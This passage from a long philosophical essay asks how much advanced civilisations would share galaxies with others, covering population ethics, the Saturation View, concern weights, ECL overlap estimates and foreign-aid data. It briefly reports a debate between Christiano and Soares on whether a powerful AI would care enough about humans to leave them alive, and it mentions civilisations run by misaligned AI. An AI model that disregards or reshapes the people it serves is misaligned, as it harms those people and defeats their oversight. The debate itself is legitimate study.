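For a civilisation deciding whether to share, these results mean that the number of people supported matters again, but they leave it uncertain whether supporting more people makes things better or worse. Suppose an average utilitarian could hand over galaxies that would support 10¹⁵ people with a welfare of 1. Each of those lives counts as a gain of 1 if the background average is 0, but as a loss of 1 if the average is 2. In the second case, the agent would give up resources to prevent the gift. An egalitarian civilisation would tend to favour recipients who are badly off, because its theory approaches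 one that gives priority to them.

The background average is very hard to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if the background consists mainly of small animals, many of which die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If the background consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be anything from very high to very low.

Other civilisations could also manipulate the background. In another of the paper's examples, average utilitarians live in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of beings with welfare close to zero and send proof of this to the Milky Way. The average utilitarians then have to act almost like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans intended.

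### How large the background is

Earth's past alone provides a large background population for ordinary decisions. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. They multiply 100 billion mammals alive at any time by a death rate of 10% a year and by 66 million years. If all vertebrates count, the total is at least 5 × 10²⁰. If animals count in proportion to their lifespans and their number of cortical neurons, the mammals are still equivalent to about 10¹³ human lives.

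These numbers are all small compared with the population of a civilisation that has spread across galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that such a civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Only other civilisations could make the background population larger than that, and the evidence for them is indirect. Measurements have found no curvature in the observable universe, which implies that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could reach. If life arises in many places, about 99% or more of it should therefore be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident of this claim than of their count of past animals, because nobody has found any extraterrestrial life.

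If the universe were only 154 times as large as the reachable part, and other civilisations filled the rest as densely as humanity filled its own part, the marginal value of resources under a logarithmic value function would fall by about 0.6% as humanity used everything within reach. So the near-linearity argument can hold without an enormous universe, as long as other civilisations inhabit the rest of it.

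A background population smaller than the one the agent can affect produces an intermediate result. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume that ten billion people are alive with a welfare of 1, that future people would have a welfare of 2, that average welfare in the background population is 0 and that the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. With no background population, an average utilitarian would give up 0.02 units of welfare per person to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and the number of future people hardly affects this amount. With a background population of 10¹³, the sacrifice is about 2,000 times as large, but the number of future people still makes little difference. With a background population of 10²⁰, the sacrifice is about ten million times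 the original 0.02 units, as in the critical-level theory, and is proportional to the number of future people.

Tarsney and Thomas leave aside the case of an infinite universe, which seems to have the largest possible background population, because an infinite population may have no well-defined average or distribution of welfare.

### Nearly linear concern can be very weak

If the universe already contains a great deal of welfare, an agent whose values have diminishing returns in the universe's total will value its own additions almost linearly. But even another flourishing galaxy may then add very little value by that measure. If the agent also has private aims, this low added value affects the share of its resources that goes to improving the universe's total.

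Suppose an agent with 20 billion galaxies values the logarithm of the number it keeps for private use, plus k times the logarithm of the total number of flourishing galaxies in the universe. Galaxies it keeps add nothing to that total, and other civilisations already account for a million times as many flourishing galaxies as the agent controls. Even when the agent keeps everything, its last galaxy adds a million times as much to the first logarithm as it would add to the second if given away. The agent therefore gives nothing away unless k is more than a million.

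In the earlier case of logarithmic private aims and linear concern, the giver kept 100 galaxies and gave away the rest. The value of helping was fixed at k per galaxy in that case, but here it is k divided by the number of flourishing galaxies that already exist. Two agents may therefore both have nearly linear concern for others, yet one gives away almost everything and the other gives nothing.

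Doubt about whether the background exists can matter more than the best estimate of its size. Tarsney and Thomas extend their results to risky choices only when a large enough background is certain to exist. Suppose the agent in the last example has k = 0.01 and thinks there is a 10% chance that no other galaxies are flourishing, in which case the universe depends on its gift. In the other 90% of cases its gift adds almost no value, so it decides as if only the 10% mattered and gives away about 0.1% of its resources, or 20 million galaxies. It would give nothing if it were certain of the large background.

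### The difference one's own civilisation makes

Some agents may value only the difference their own civilisation makes. Such a civilisation counts the galaxies it fills with good lives and ignores what happens beyond its influence. Its returns diminish as it fills more galaxies, regardless of welfare elsewhere, so it can become sated and have resources to spare.

A bound on the value of that difference produces a surplus only if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, it is low enough for the civilisation to get close to it. If a capped function reached half of its limit only at 20 trillion galaxies, its marginal value would fall by just 0.2% as the civilisation used its first 20 billion. The function 10x/(x + 9) reaches half of its limit at nine galaxies, so nearly everything after the first few thousand is surplus.

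What the agent does with a surplus depends on whether the good its gifts do counts towards the same total as the good it does at home. Suppose it adds the two together and applies one capped function to the sum. When the sum is large, another good deed abroad adds as little value as another at home. Like the agent with universe-wide values, it gives a galaxy to whoever would use it best. The 9% share for capped functions requires two separate functions, one for the agent's own aims and one for the recipient's benefit.

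How the agent weighs good against bad also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider agents that value good things and bad things on separate bounded curves. Suppose the curves are symmetrical and the common-sense utopia takes an agent at least halfway to the upper limit. Then one star system's worth of suffering takes it about halfway to the lower limit, even if the rest of the affectable universe is flourishing. If both curves are 10x/(x + 9), preventing a single galaxy of suffering is worth 1 to the agent, while adding a flourishing galaxy to 20 billion others is worth almost nothing. The agent would therefore spend its surplus on preventing suffering wherever it could. It would also hesitate to give galaxies to a civilisation that might cause suffering, because it would count that suffering as part of the difference it made.

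Subtracting the bad from the good before applying a single curve avoids this. But a future with a million galaxies of suffering, a million of flourishing and one small utopia would then count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that such a small addition could matter so much.

They also object that difference-making views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. For example, suppose a civilisation beyond the agent's influence has filled either no galaxies or ten, with equal probability. The agent can either fill ten galaxies whatever the other civilisation has done, or start a project whose success depends on the same unknown fact as that civilisation's existence.

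| | The other civilisation has none | The other civilisation has ten | Possible universe totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Agent fills 10 | Agent fills 10 | 10 or 20 |
| Project | Agent fills 21 | Agent fills 1 | 11 or 21 |

Each total has a probability of one half, so anyone who wants a better universe should choose the project. But an agent that values its own contribution at its square root gets 3.16 from the safe option and an average of 2.79 from the project, so it chooses the safe option, which is worse for the universe.

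Tarsney and Thomas discuss a related proposal, on which agents apply their theory only to the part of the universe they can still affect. The proposal has some appeal because it explains why the welfare of ancient people seems irrelevant to decisions today, and it frees agents from estimating the welfare of civilisations they will never see. These considerations are probably also the best defence of difference-making values.

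Tarsney and Thomas reply that making the world better is a compelling reason to act, and that it's much harder to explain why an agent should improve its own region while making the universe worse. They also show that agents who accept the same theory at different times can work against each other. In their example, two agents each want the highest average welfare in the part of the universe they can still affect. The first can create one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second agent acts, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. The second can then create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If the person with a welfare of −1 is alive, the second agent creates three people, because that raises the average more. Otherwise it creates one. The first agent therefore creates the person with a welfare of −1 so that the second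 will create three people. Both agents would have preferred the person with a welfare of 0 followed by the three with a welfare of 5.

These are strong objections to difference-making as an account of what makes the universe better, but they have less force against an agent that never claimed to be improving the universe. A civilisation can consistently want a million galaxies for its own art and history while being indifferent to how much art exists elsewhere. But if it also says it helps others for the sake of their welfare, it is hard to see why a life it saved should count and an equally good life that someone else saved should not.

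### Lives of one kind

A civilisation might value an additional life less if many similar lives already exist, but not just because many lives exist. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) turns this idea into a formal theory. William MacAskill, who published the draft in April, is developing it with Christian Tarsney.

The draft starts from a problem for theories based only on how much welfare there is and who has it. With digital minds, a future civilisation might find the kind of life that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it as often as physics allows. Total utilitarians, average utilitarians and most others would regard this as the best use of the universe. MacAskill thinks a world with a great variety of excellent lives would be better, even if the copied life were slightly happier than any of them.

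The theory calculates the value of a world in four steps:

1. Every life or experience has a type and a level of welfare. The type consists of its qualities, such as its complexity, its emotional character and what it is about. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together.
2. Each life or experience adds "intensity" at its own place in the landscape, in proportion to its welfare. It adds less at nearby places and nothing beyond a certain distance.
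3. At each place, a concave function with an upper limit converts the total intensity into local value, which the draft calls illumination. The more near-duplicates there are, the less the next one adds.
4. The value of the world is the sum of the local values over the whole landscape, minus a similar sum for lives or experiences with negative welfare.

In symbols, with a sum in place of the integral that the draft uses for a continuous landscape:

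V = Σ C(s)·φ(I⁺(s)) − Σ C(s)·φ(I⁻(s))

Here s is a place in the landscape, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities there from positive and negative welfare, φ is the concave function, which approaches 1, and C(s) is the most value the place can contribute.

In a toy version, the landscape is a grid of nine cells and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Most lives spread their intensity over their own cell and the adjacent ones. A world that repeats a single type of life stays below a value of 6 however many copies it contains, while a world with every type can approach 9.

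On the Saturation View, a second copy of a life adds almost as much value as the first. In *The Saturation View*, a May 2026 post answering readers' comments on the draft, MacAskill contrasts the theory with the idea that two identical experiences are really one, so that a copy adds nothing. Once copies have become common, changing a trivial detail doesn't make a new life add much more value, because it is in nearly the same place in the landscape.

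### Civilisations like and unlike one's own

On this theory, lives on the far side of the universe can reduce the value of creating similar ones here. Suppose φ(x) = x/(x + 1), as in the toy version, and other civilisations have already brought the intensity at the agent's own place in the landscape to 9. One more unit there raises φ by about 0.009, while the same unit at a place with no intensity raises it by 0.5, or 55 times as much. The agent would do better to support a civilisation whose lives are unlike any others than to create more lives of its own kind.

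How much support the unlike civilisation deserves depends on how common its way of life already is. If similar civilisations exist in many other places, it has no special claim to support. Even if it is unique, the reason to help it weakens as it grows, because its own members gradually make that way of life more common.

The agent may also be able to create such lives itself. If it can do so with no more resources than the other civilisation would need, it gains the same variety by keeping its galaxies and using some of them for alien forms of life. It has a reason to hand galaxies over only if the other civilisation is better at producing those lives, or if the agent doesn't know how to produce them. A civilisation that has never met another plausibly wouldn't know how. MacAskill notes that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible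 value if all of them were inspired by human life.

Galaxy-scale resources might not be enough to saturate the landscape. To explain how the theory could be almost linear in ordinary cases, Forethought suggests a landscape of at least 10²⁴ cells and considers a case in which more than 10³⁶ near-copies are needed to get halfway to the limit for one type. Suppose a civilisation creates the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's estimate. If they are all alike, there are 10¹⁶ times as many as are needed to get halfway. If they are spread evenly over 10²⁴ cells, each cell gets 10²⁸, one hundred-millionth of the number needed. The diverse civilisation would still have nearly linear returns after using all its resources, so it would have no surplus to give away. These numbers are only examples, and much smaller ones would give a different answer.

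If whole lives are the basic units, the theory can also favour giving a small benefit to a person with a very unusual life over giving a larger one to a worse-off person whose life is like many others. MacAskill regards this as a major reason to apply the theory to experiences instead. An unusual person and an ordinary one can both feel relief from pain, so helping either adds much the same kind of experience. For the same reason, a flourishing but exotic civilisation would have less of an advantage over a poor and familiar one.

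Even so, a reader worried that the theory would favour giving extra resources to a few wealthy people with a rare way of life over sharing them equally. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but points out that welfare isn't part of a life's type, so making people richer adds variety only if it also changes what their lives are like. If variety stays the same, more inequality is never an improvement.

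### Objections to the Saturation View

Many philosophers think that a choice between two populations shouldn't depend on people whom neither option affects. It seems odd that someone deciding whether to create new lives should need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise this objection in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* against a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation. That theory makes the Egyptians irrelevant, but the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem just as irrelevant. The Saturation View faces the same objection, and distant aliens make it worse, since an agent might need to know about lives it can never observe.

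Forethought accepts that unaffected people can matter on this theory, because no theory that values variety can avoid that. A theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson implies that, given some standard assumptions, only total utilitarianism and other critical-level theories make unaffected people completely irrelevant. But on the Saturation View, aliens matter only if their lives are close to ours in the landscape, and small populations will rarely overlap if each life affects only a tiny area. The draft also argues that if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem quite natural to take that into account before creating another.

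This reply is convincing for choices on the scale of human history, but less so for a civilisation that fills galaxies. As the draft acknowledges, the chance of overlap becomes significant when populations are large. An agent with billions of galaxies would have to guess which parts of the landscape unseen civilisations have already filled. It might reasonably assume that lives that evolve easily, including lives like its own, are common elsewhere, and that strange ones are rare.

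The difficulty is more severe in an infinite universe. A reader of MacAskill's replies argues that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience already exists infinitely many times, so no finite action could add any value. Forethought anticipates this argument in its draft and says that we may well live in such a universe. One could accept the conclusion, but MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, so that another good life always adds an infinitesimal amount of value. Helping would then still be better than doing nothing. But any private aim with an ordinary finite value would outweigh that gain, so an agent with both kinds of value would share only what it had no private use for.

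Elliott Thornley also objects that nobody benefits from the variety. If everyone has the same best possible life, the only way to create variety is to make some lives worse, which makes no other life better. Counting this change as an improvement violates the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has already accepted that the pattern of lives can matter apart from its effect on each person, and that under a strict Pareto principle, nature, art and knowledge would have no independent value either. He also compares a population with a single life. Most people would choose a long life with many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even though some moments of the varied life would be less good.

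The first reply explains what the theory commits people to but gives a critic no reason to accept it. The second depends on treating separate people like moments of one life. MacAskill says the objection loses its force if the distinction between persons has no moral importance, but many people think it does have moral importance. In a single life, the person who gives up the best moment also enjoys the variety, but when a civilisation turns down a neighbour's request for galaxies because the neighbour's happy lives are too common, those who lose get nothing in return.

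Negative welfare causes the most trouble for the theory, and Forethought considers the treatment of highly negative worlds the strongest argument against it. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, then once a universe contains enough of one kind of misery, adding more hardly makes it worse. Adding a vast amount of familiar suffering together with one barely good life of a new kind could even be better than doing nothing. An agent with these values would have little reason to rescue a civilisation whose misery was common elsewhere.

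The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness levels off. Such an agent would always have a strong reason to help civilisations that suffer, however many there were. But it would also prefer certain, enormous suffering to a near-certain utopia that carried a minuscule risk of sufficiently greater suffering. MacAskill favours the symmetrical version by default but leaves the question open. He suggests a very distant lower limit would at least confine the problem to universes with astronomical numbers of near-identical suffering beings.

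## How much the welfare of other civilisations counts

The examples so far have usually set the concern weight, k, at 0.01 for convenience. Finding a realistic figure is hard, partly because people who say they care about aliens can mean different things by it.

### Welfare, preferences and values

An agent can care about aliens' welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. It can care about their preferences, meaning whether they get what they want. Or it can care about their values, and want the universe to contain more of whatever they think is good, even in places they will never see.

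Imagine a civilisation devoted to carving moons into monuments. The work is dangerous and painful, but the carvers regard the hardship as part of their tradition. They refuse machines and medicine and want to keep carving by hand. They also believe that every carved moon makes the universe better, whoever carved it. An agent with a spare galaxy could use it for them in several ways.

| Use of the galaxy | The carvers' welfare | Their preferences | Their values |
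|---|---|---|---|
| Supply them with medicine and safe machines | Large gain | They refuse such help | A few more carved moons |
| Leave it for them to carve by hand | Little change, since their lives stay hard | Large gain | More carved moons, slowly |
| Carve its moons with machines, far away | No effect | They wanted to do the carving | The most carved moons |

The agent therefore needs a separate concern weight for each column. An agent that gives welfare a weight of 1 and the rest 0 sends medicine, while one that does the same for values carves moons. Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants would separate welfare from preferences less sharply. But many of them exclude wishes that have nothing to do with one's own life, and a wish about moons in another part of the universe seems to be one of those.

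If the carvers are permanently out of reach, an agent that cares only about their welfare can do nothing for them. It could create happy new beings who resemble them, but that would not help the carvers.

A civilisation might also have preferences and values but no welfare. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, argues that a species could develop advanced science without being conscious. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at 1:2 or 1:3, and gives a one-in-four chance that his picture of consciousness contains huge mistakes. Concern for welfare, however strong, gives no reason to help a civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Soares thinks humanity might still, on reflection, value such a civilisation for its history, culture and conversation.

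### Impartial concern

On an impartial view such as total utilitarianism, a benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so k is 1 for welfare. If returns are logarithmic for everyone, a giver with k = 1 splits its 20 billion galaxies equally among itself and 1,000 recipients that start with nothing, keeping about 20 million.

Uncertainty can lead even an impartial agent to give the welfare of other civilisations an effective weight below 1. If it maximises expected value and thinks there is a 30% chance that the recipients are conscious, it would act as though k were 0.3. It also has to compare units of welfare across species with very different minds, and an error in that comparison affects the gift in the same way as an error in k.

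Being impartial about welfare doesn't require being impartial about values. The utilitarian can count the carvers' pain as much as anyone else's and still place no value on carved moons. Soares makes a similar distinction when he defends cosmopolitan values. He means concern for all kinds of minds, which he says is not the same as averaging every agent's goals. A good cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that a friendly, diverse and conscious species will settle a galaxy than that something will turn it into paperclips.

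Many people reject full impartiality even among humans. They think that parents may favour their own children and a country may put its citizens first, but that strangers still count. This view puts k between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine its value.

Soares also denies that any standard independent of an agent's own values could require it to care. If that is right, a moral argument for a high k can persuade only agents that already accept its premises, and a civilisation with k = 0 need not have made a mistake. Someone who believes in moral facts that bind every rational agent would disagree, and might expect advanced civilisations to discover those facts and move towards k = 1.

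### An estimate of 18%

Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives an explicit number for how much to care about values before considering any cooperative reasons. Those reasons come from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise.

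Finnveden assigns each civilisation an overlap, v, between its universe-wide values and ours. An overlap of 1 means we care as much about a benefit to its values as about an equal benefit to our own. If one civilisation's overlap is half another's, benefiting the first for certain is worth as much to us as a 50% chance of benefiting the second. The average overlap, f, is the weight we give to the values of a random civilisation. Given a choice between benefiting a random civilisation's values by 1 unit and our own by x units, we should favour our own only if x is greater than f.

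To estimate f, Finnveden considers two possibilities for what his own values might turn out to be:

- With a probability of one third, he ends up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure and the absence of pain. He guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would value the same thing.
- With a probability of two thirds, he ends up with complex values that depend on many accidents of human evolution. He guesses that he would then value benefits to distant evolved civilisations at 10% of benefits to his own values.

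The average is

f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%

Finnveden calls the inputs "pretty wild guesses" and says nobody should take them too seriously. He also notes that averaging over the two possibilities is not obviously a correct way to handle moral uncertainty. Changing the inputs changes the answer a lot. All the rows after the first are illustrations.

| Chance of simple values | Civilisations that share them | Weight if values are complex | Average |
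|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 10% | 18% |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 1% | 12% |
| 1/10 | ⅓ | 10% | 12% |
| 1/10 | ⅓ | 1% | 4% |
| ⅔ | ⅔ | 10% | 48% |

The estimate also leaves out civilisations with purely local values, such as those that care only about their own planet, and civilisations controlled by misaligned AI. These exclusions suit Finnveden's purpose, because he doubts that either group's choices are relevantly correlated with ours. But a giver that doesn't know what kind of civilisation it is helping can't exclude them. If these groups made up half of all civilisations and the giver placed no weight on their values, the average would fall to 9%.

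Soares is more pessimistic about alien values. He guesses that a universe run by a random alien species would be better than an empty one, but orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans, even humans who never built superintelligent machines. That would put the weight at 1% or less. Neither he nor Finnveden has any evidence about actual aliens, so the gap between their estimates mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the weight.

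Even a reliable figure for overlap would not directly determine what share of resources an agent should give another civilisation. With k = 0.18 and logarithmic returns on both sides, the formula gives a share of 15%, but it treats the other civilisation's success as a separate good with its own returns, and overlap need not work that way. An agent that cares only about its own values should leave each galaxy to whoever would produce more of what it values, which is usually the agent itself when values overlap only partly. Overlap measures how much the agent should mind if another civilisation gets a galaxy. The agent usually needs a further reason to give one away, such as wanting the others to get what they value because they value it.

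### How much kindness to expect

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, uses "kindness" to mean something close to wanting others to get what they want just because they want it. He and Soares disagree about how common kindness is. They were debating whether a powerful AI would care enough about humans to leave them alive, but most of the arguments apply to any agent that meets a weaker one.

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth. People care a little about what cows want, for instance, although they kill cows when it serves their other goals. He claims only that powerful agents might make a trivial effort to help, not that they would make large sacrifices.

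Even a tiny share of an agent's resources is enormous if the agent holds many galaxies. If it holds 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a millionth of its resources is 20,000 galaxies and a billionth is 20 galaxies. A trillionth is still two billion stars, far more than a civilisation on one planet would need to survive. But we can't infer the agent's concern weight from the share of resources alone.

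Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only advanced minds anyone has observed, have some of this concern. He argues that the trait wasn't cherry-picked to make humans look typical, since any species might wonder whether a stronger one would be kind to it. He adds that an agent with a messy collection of preferences has many ways to end up with at least a trillionth of them being kind, and that evolution would select only weakly against kindness that uses so few resources.

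Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sides with Soares, attributes human kindness to about ten contingent facts. Among other things, early humans needed to trade favours, couldn't track them or kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list should make kindness seem less unusual. If ten factors each add a little, other species will have their own mixture of such factors, and a sum of many independent contributions tends to vary less than a single one. This reply would fail if kindness required all ten factors at once, since a longer list would then make it rarer, but nothing in the list suggests that it does.

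Soares's stronger reply concerns the form kindness would take. A benefactor might spend a trillionth of its resources granting wishes, and only the most careful recipients would survive what they wished for. It could satisfy the preferences people state, those their choices reveal, or those they would have after long reflection, and these can lead to very different futures. A baby's preferences give little guidance on whether the baby should ever grow up.

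He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would likewise try to teach it friendship instead of granting its wishes. In general, an agent with a small amount of concern for others will not give them what they want, however few resources that takes, if it can use the same resources for something similar that it likes better. For example, an agent that cares a little about the carvers may use all the resources it sets aside for them to remove their wish to carve.

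Christiano thinks this overstates the difficulty. He argues that most people who saw that the recipients hated their help would try something else, and that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent afraid of doing harm could leave the aliens alone. That seems right for aliens who already have enough to live on, so leaving resources unclaimed requires less knowledge of the recipients than most other forms of help. But it also gives them power they may not yet know how to use, which is one of the dangers Soares has in mind.

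A further objection is that an agent may abandon kindness to existing agents after reflection, because it sees no reason to favour minds that happen to exist over minds it could create and would prefer to be kind to. An agent persuaded by this might care enormously about welfare and still take a weak neighbour's star. Many humans feel a special duty to those who already exist, but total utilitarians don't.

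The exchange persuaded Soares that a random powerful mind was more likely than he had supposed to have some preferences about existing agents, though he thought it might still reshape those agents to suit itself. Christiano's argument therefore makes it hard to assume that k is exactly zero for evolved civilisations, but it gives much stronger support to the claim that they would care about others in some way than to the claim that they would care in the way the recipients would choose.

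### Civilisations with abhorrent practices

The carvers mostly harm themselves, but Soares also imagines intelligent ants that would kill humans and lay eggs in their bodies if humans were not so well defended. The ants are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species in their territory. Soares would stay friendly towards the ants even though they feel nothing in return, but he would not compromise with their indifference by caring less about the Fuzzies. He would try to buy the Fuzzies' safety through trade, because war wastes resources.

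An agent with this attitude has a positive concern weight for the ants' welfare and a negative one for some of their values. It wants individual ants to live well, but it would give up resources to stop them from achieving part of what they want. These aims can conflict, because the ants could use the same galaxy both to live well and to pursue the values the agent opposes.

As an illustration, suppose the agent is fully impartial about the ants' welfare, which follows the natural logarithm of 1 + y when they receive y galaxies. Each galaxy also lets them destroy more weaker species, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.01. It then values the gift at

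ln(1 + y) − 0.01y

The gift's net value is highest at 99 galaxies. Beyond about 650, the gift is worse than giving nothing. If the agent counts the loss at 1 or more per galaxy, it gives nothing.

The agent's own wealth hardly affects this result. Even an agent with no use for its last ten billion galaxies would rather leave them empty than give them to the ants.

The agent may be able to separate the two effects by choosing what to give. It could supply medicine and comfortable habitats but no means of expansion, or keep the galaxies itself and invite individual ants to live there. Both options favour the ants' welfare over their preferences, as sending medicine to the carvers does. The agent could also attach conditions to a gift, but the expansion of the universe makes them hard to enforce. Once the ants hold a distant galaxy, the agent may never reach it again.

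If the ants are permanently out of reach, the agent can't save the Fuzzies. It can act on the negative weight only by declining to create things in its own galaxies that the ants would have valued.

A few such civilisations could also considerably lower the average weight for a random recipient. Finnveden takes average overlap to lie between 0 and 1, but an individual civilisation's values could have negative weight for the agent. If a tenth of civilisations had a weight of −1 and the rest averaged 18%, the overall average would be only about 6%. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart should help the others and give the abhorrent ones as little power as possible. But an outside agent could easily mistake the carvers' painful tradition for cruelty, and if it gives negative weight to every civilisation with a disturbing custom, it will find few worth helping.

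### What people give to strangers now

Foreign aid gives one rough measure of human concern for distant strangers. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in official aid in 2025. This was 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in December 2026. Norway gave the largest share, 1.03%, and only three other countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

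If rich and poor countries were the giver and recipient in the simple model, giving 0.26% would fit a k of about 0.0026 with logarithms on both sides, or about 0.05 with square roots. That share is 2,600 times the millionth that Christiano mentions. This supports his claim that humans spend more than a millionth on those weaker than themselves, although the weaker party here is other humans.

Aid is a poor measure of terminal concern, however. Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* explains that official aid includes loans on favourable terms as well as grants, and leaves out most military and peacekeeping spending. Official aid also excludes private donations. Some of the money is spent in the donor country. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes 13.2% of the total to hosting refugees there. Without that spending,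 aid is about 0.23% of national income.

Security and politics evidently also affect how much countries give and to whom, so their aid spending could overstate their concern for strangers' welfare. Counting payments through European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries combined. Ukraine's needs are severe, but donors that cared only about welfare would probably have divided the money differently.

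Year-to-year changes in aid make it even harder to infer a stable concern weight. OECD figures show that aid rose by 4.0% in 2020 while the donors' economies shrank by 4.1%. In 2025 it fell by 23.1% while their economies grew by 1.7%. The United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%, accounted for three quarters of that fall. In April the OECD projected a further fall of 5.8% in 2026, and *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) gives a later projection of 6.9%. Americans' concern for foreigners presumably didn't halve within a year. Governments decide on aid, and a change of government can alter the amount far more than any change in the public's concern or wealth.

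There are stronger reasons not to apply the figure to an agent with billions of galaxies. Today's donors have pressing uses for money at home, such as health care and pensions. A civilisation whose members already live as long and as well as they wish does not have those needs, and if its own returns diminish faster than its concern for others, it could give a much larger share with the same k. On the other hand, today's aid goes to other humans, whose needs donors understand and whose faces they see on television. Concern for minds unlike any on Earth could be much weaker.

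The concern weight may also change. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, used surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to study how altruism depends on a person's relationship to the recipient. They found that universalism, meaning altruism that extends beyond one's own group, varies with how societies organise their economies, politics and religion. This is consistent with economic incentives and democracy partly shaping how far altruism extends. If institutions make this much difference among humans alive today, a civilisation that has spent millions of years settling galaxies could care about strangers far more than people do now, or hardly at all.

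## What other civilisations already hold and what sharing changes for them

In the formulas so far, the recipient starts with nothing. But any real civilisation has at least a planet and may have millions of galaxies. If its own returns diminish, a gift helps it less the more it already has.

### A gift to a civilisation that already has something

Suppose the recipient holds z galaxies before the gift and both value functions are logarithmic. The giver then chooses the gift, y, that maximises

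ln(R − y) + k·ln(z + y)

Setting the marginal values, 1/(R − y) and k/(z + y), equal gives

y = (kR − z)/(1 + k)

This holds if z is less than kR. If z is kR or more, even the first galaxy would add less value if given away than if kept, so it is best to give nothing.

Suppose a giver has 100 galaxies and k = 0.1. If the recipient has one galaxy, the best gift is about 8.2, which leaves the recipient with 9.2 and the giver with 91.8, ten times as many. If the recipient already has ten galaxies, it gets nothing. The giver tops the recipient up to a tenth of what it keeps, so each galaxy the recipient already had reduces the gift by about 0.9.

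The cut-off depends on how quickly returns diminish. The next table shows how much a recipient must hold before a giver with 20 billion galaxies gives it nothing, assuming the same returns curve for both.

| Concern weight | Both square roots | Both logarithms | Both capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.01 | 2 million | 200 million | 2 billion |
| k = 0.1 | 200 million | 2 billion | 6.3 billion |
| k = 0.5 | 5 billion | 10 billion | 14.1 billion |

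Every cut-off is below 20 billion, so a giver that favours itself at all gives nothing to an equally rich civilisation. Even at k = 1, the giver only evens out holdings, so two equally rich civilisations would exchange nothing.

With several recipients, the giver raises the poorest to a common level and skips any that are already above it. If the giver with 100 galaxies and k = 0.1 faces civilisations that hold 1, 5 and 20, it gives 7.8 to the first and 3.8 to the second, which brings both to 8.8, and gives nothing to the third.

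These results hold only if the giver values a recipient's gains according to the recipient's own diminishing returns. A giver whose concern is linear in the recipient's resources values an extra galaxy equally whether the recipient is rich or poor, so it ignores z.

### Poor and confined civilisations

Civilisations that start late will have much less space and matter than those that start early, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies out of reach. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, calculates that a civilisation starting five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times as much volume as humanity can, while one starting ten billion years from now will reach only 15% as much as humanity can. After about 100 billion years, no civilisation will be able to travel beyond its own gravitationally bound group of galaxies. Humanity's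 group has a little over 50 galaxies, which is typical.

Neighbours can also limit how far a civilisation can expand. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control and stop others like them from arising inside it. They would soon fill the universe, so any other civilisation would have to appear before then, which could explain why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history. In the model, grabby civilisations already control a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one starts. One that starts late might be surrounded almost immediately.

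If values are logarithmic and k = 0.01, a giver with 20 billion galaxies would ideally give about 198 million of them to a latecomer with 50. But after 100 billion years, the latecomer could not receive any of them. The giver could at most leave the latecomer's own group of galaxies unused, and would have to decide whether to do so billions of years before knowing if anyone would evolve there.

### What can still reach them

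A giver can tell whether a galaxy is already too far away to help from its redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. According to *A Map of the Universe*, the limit of humanity's reach is now at a redshift of 1.69.

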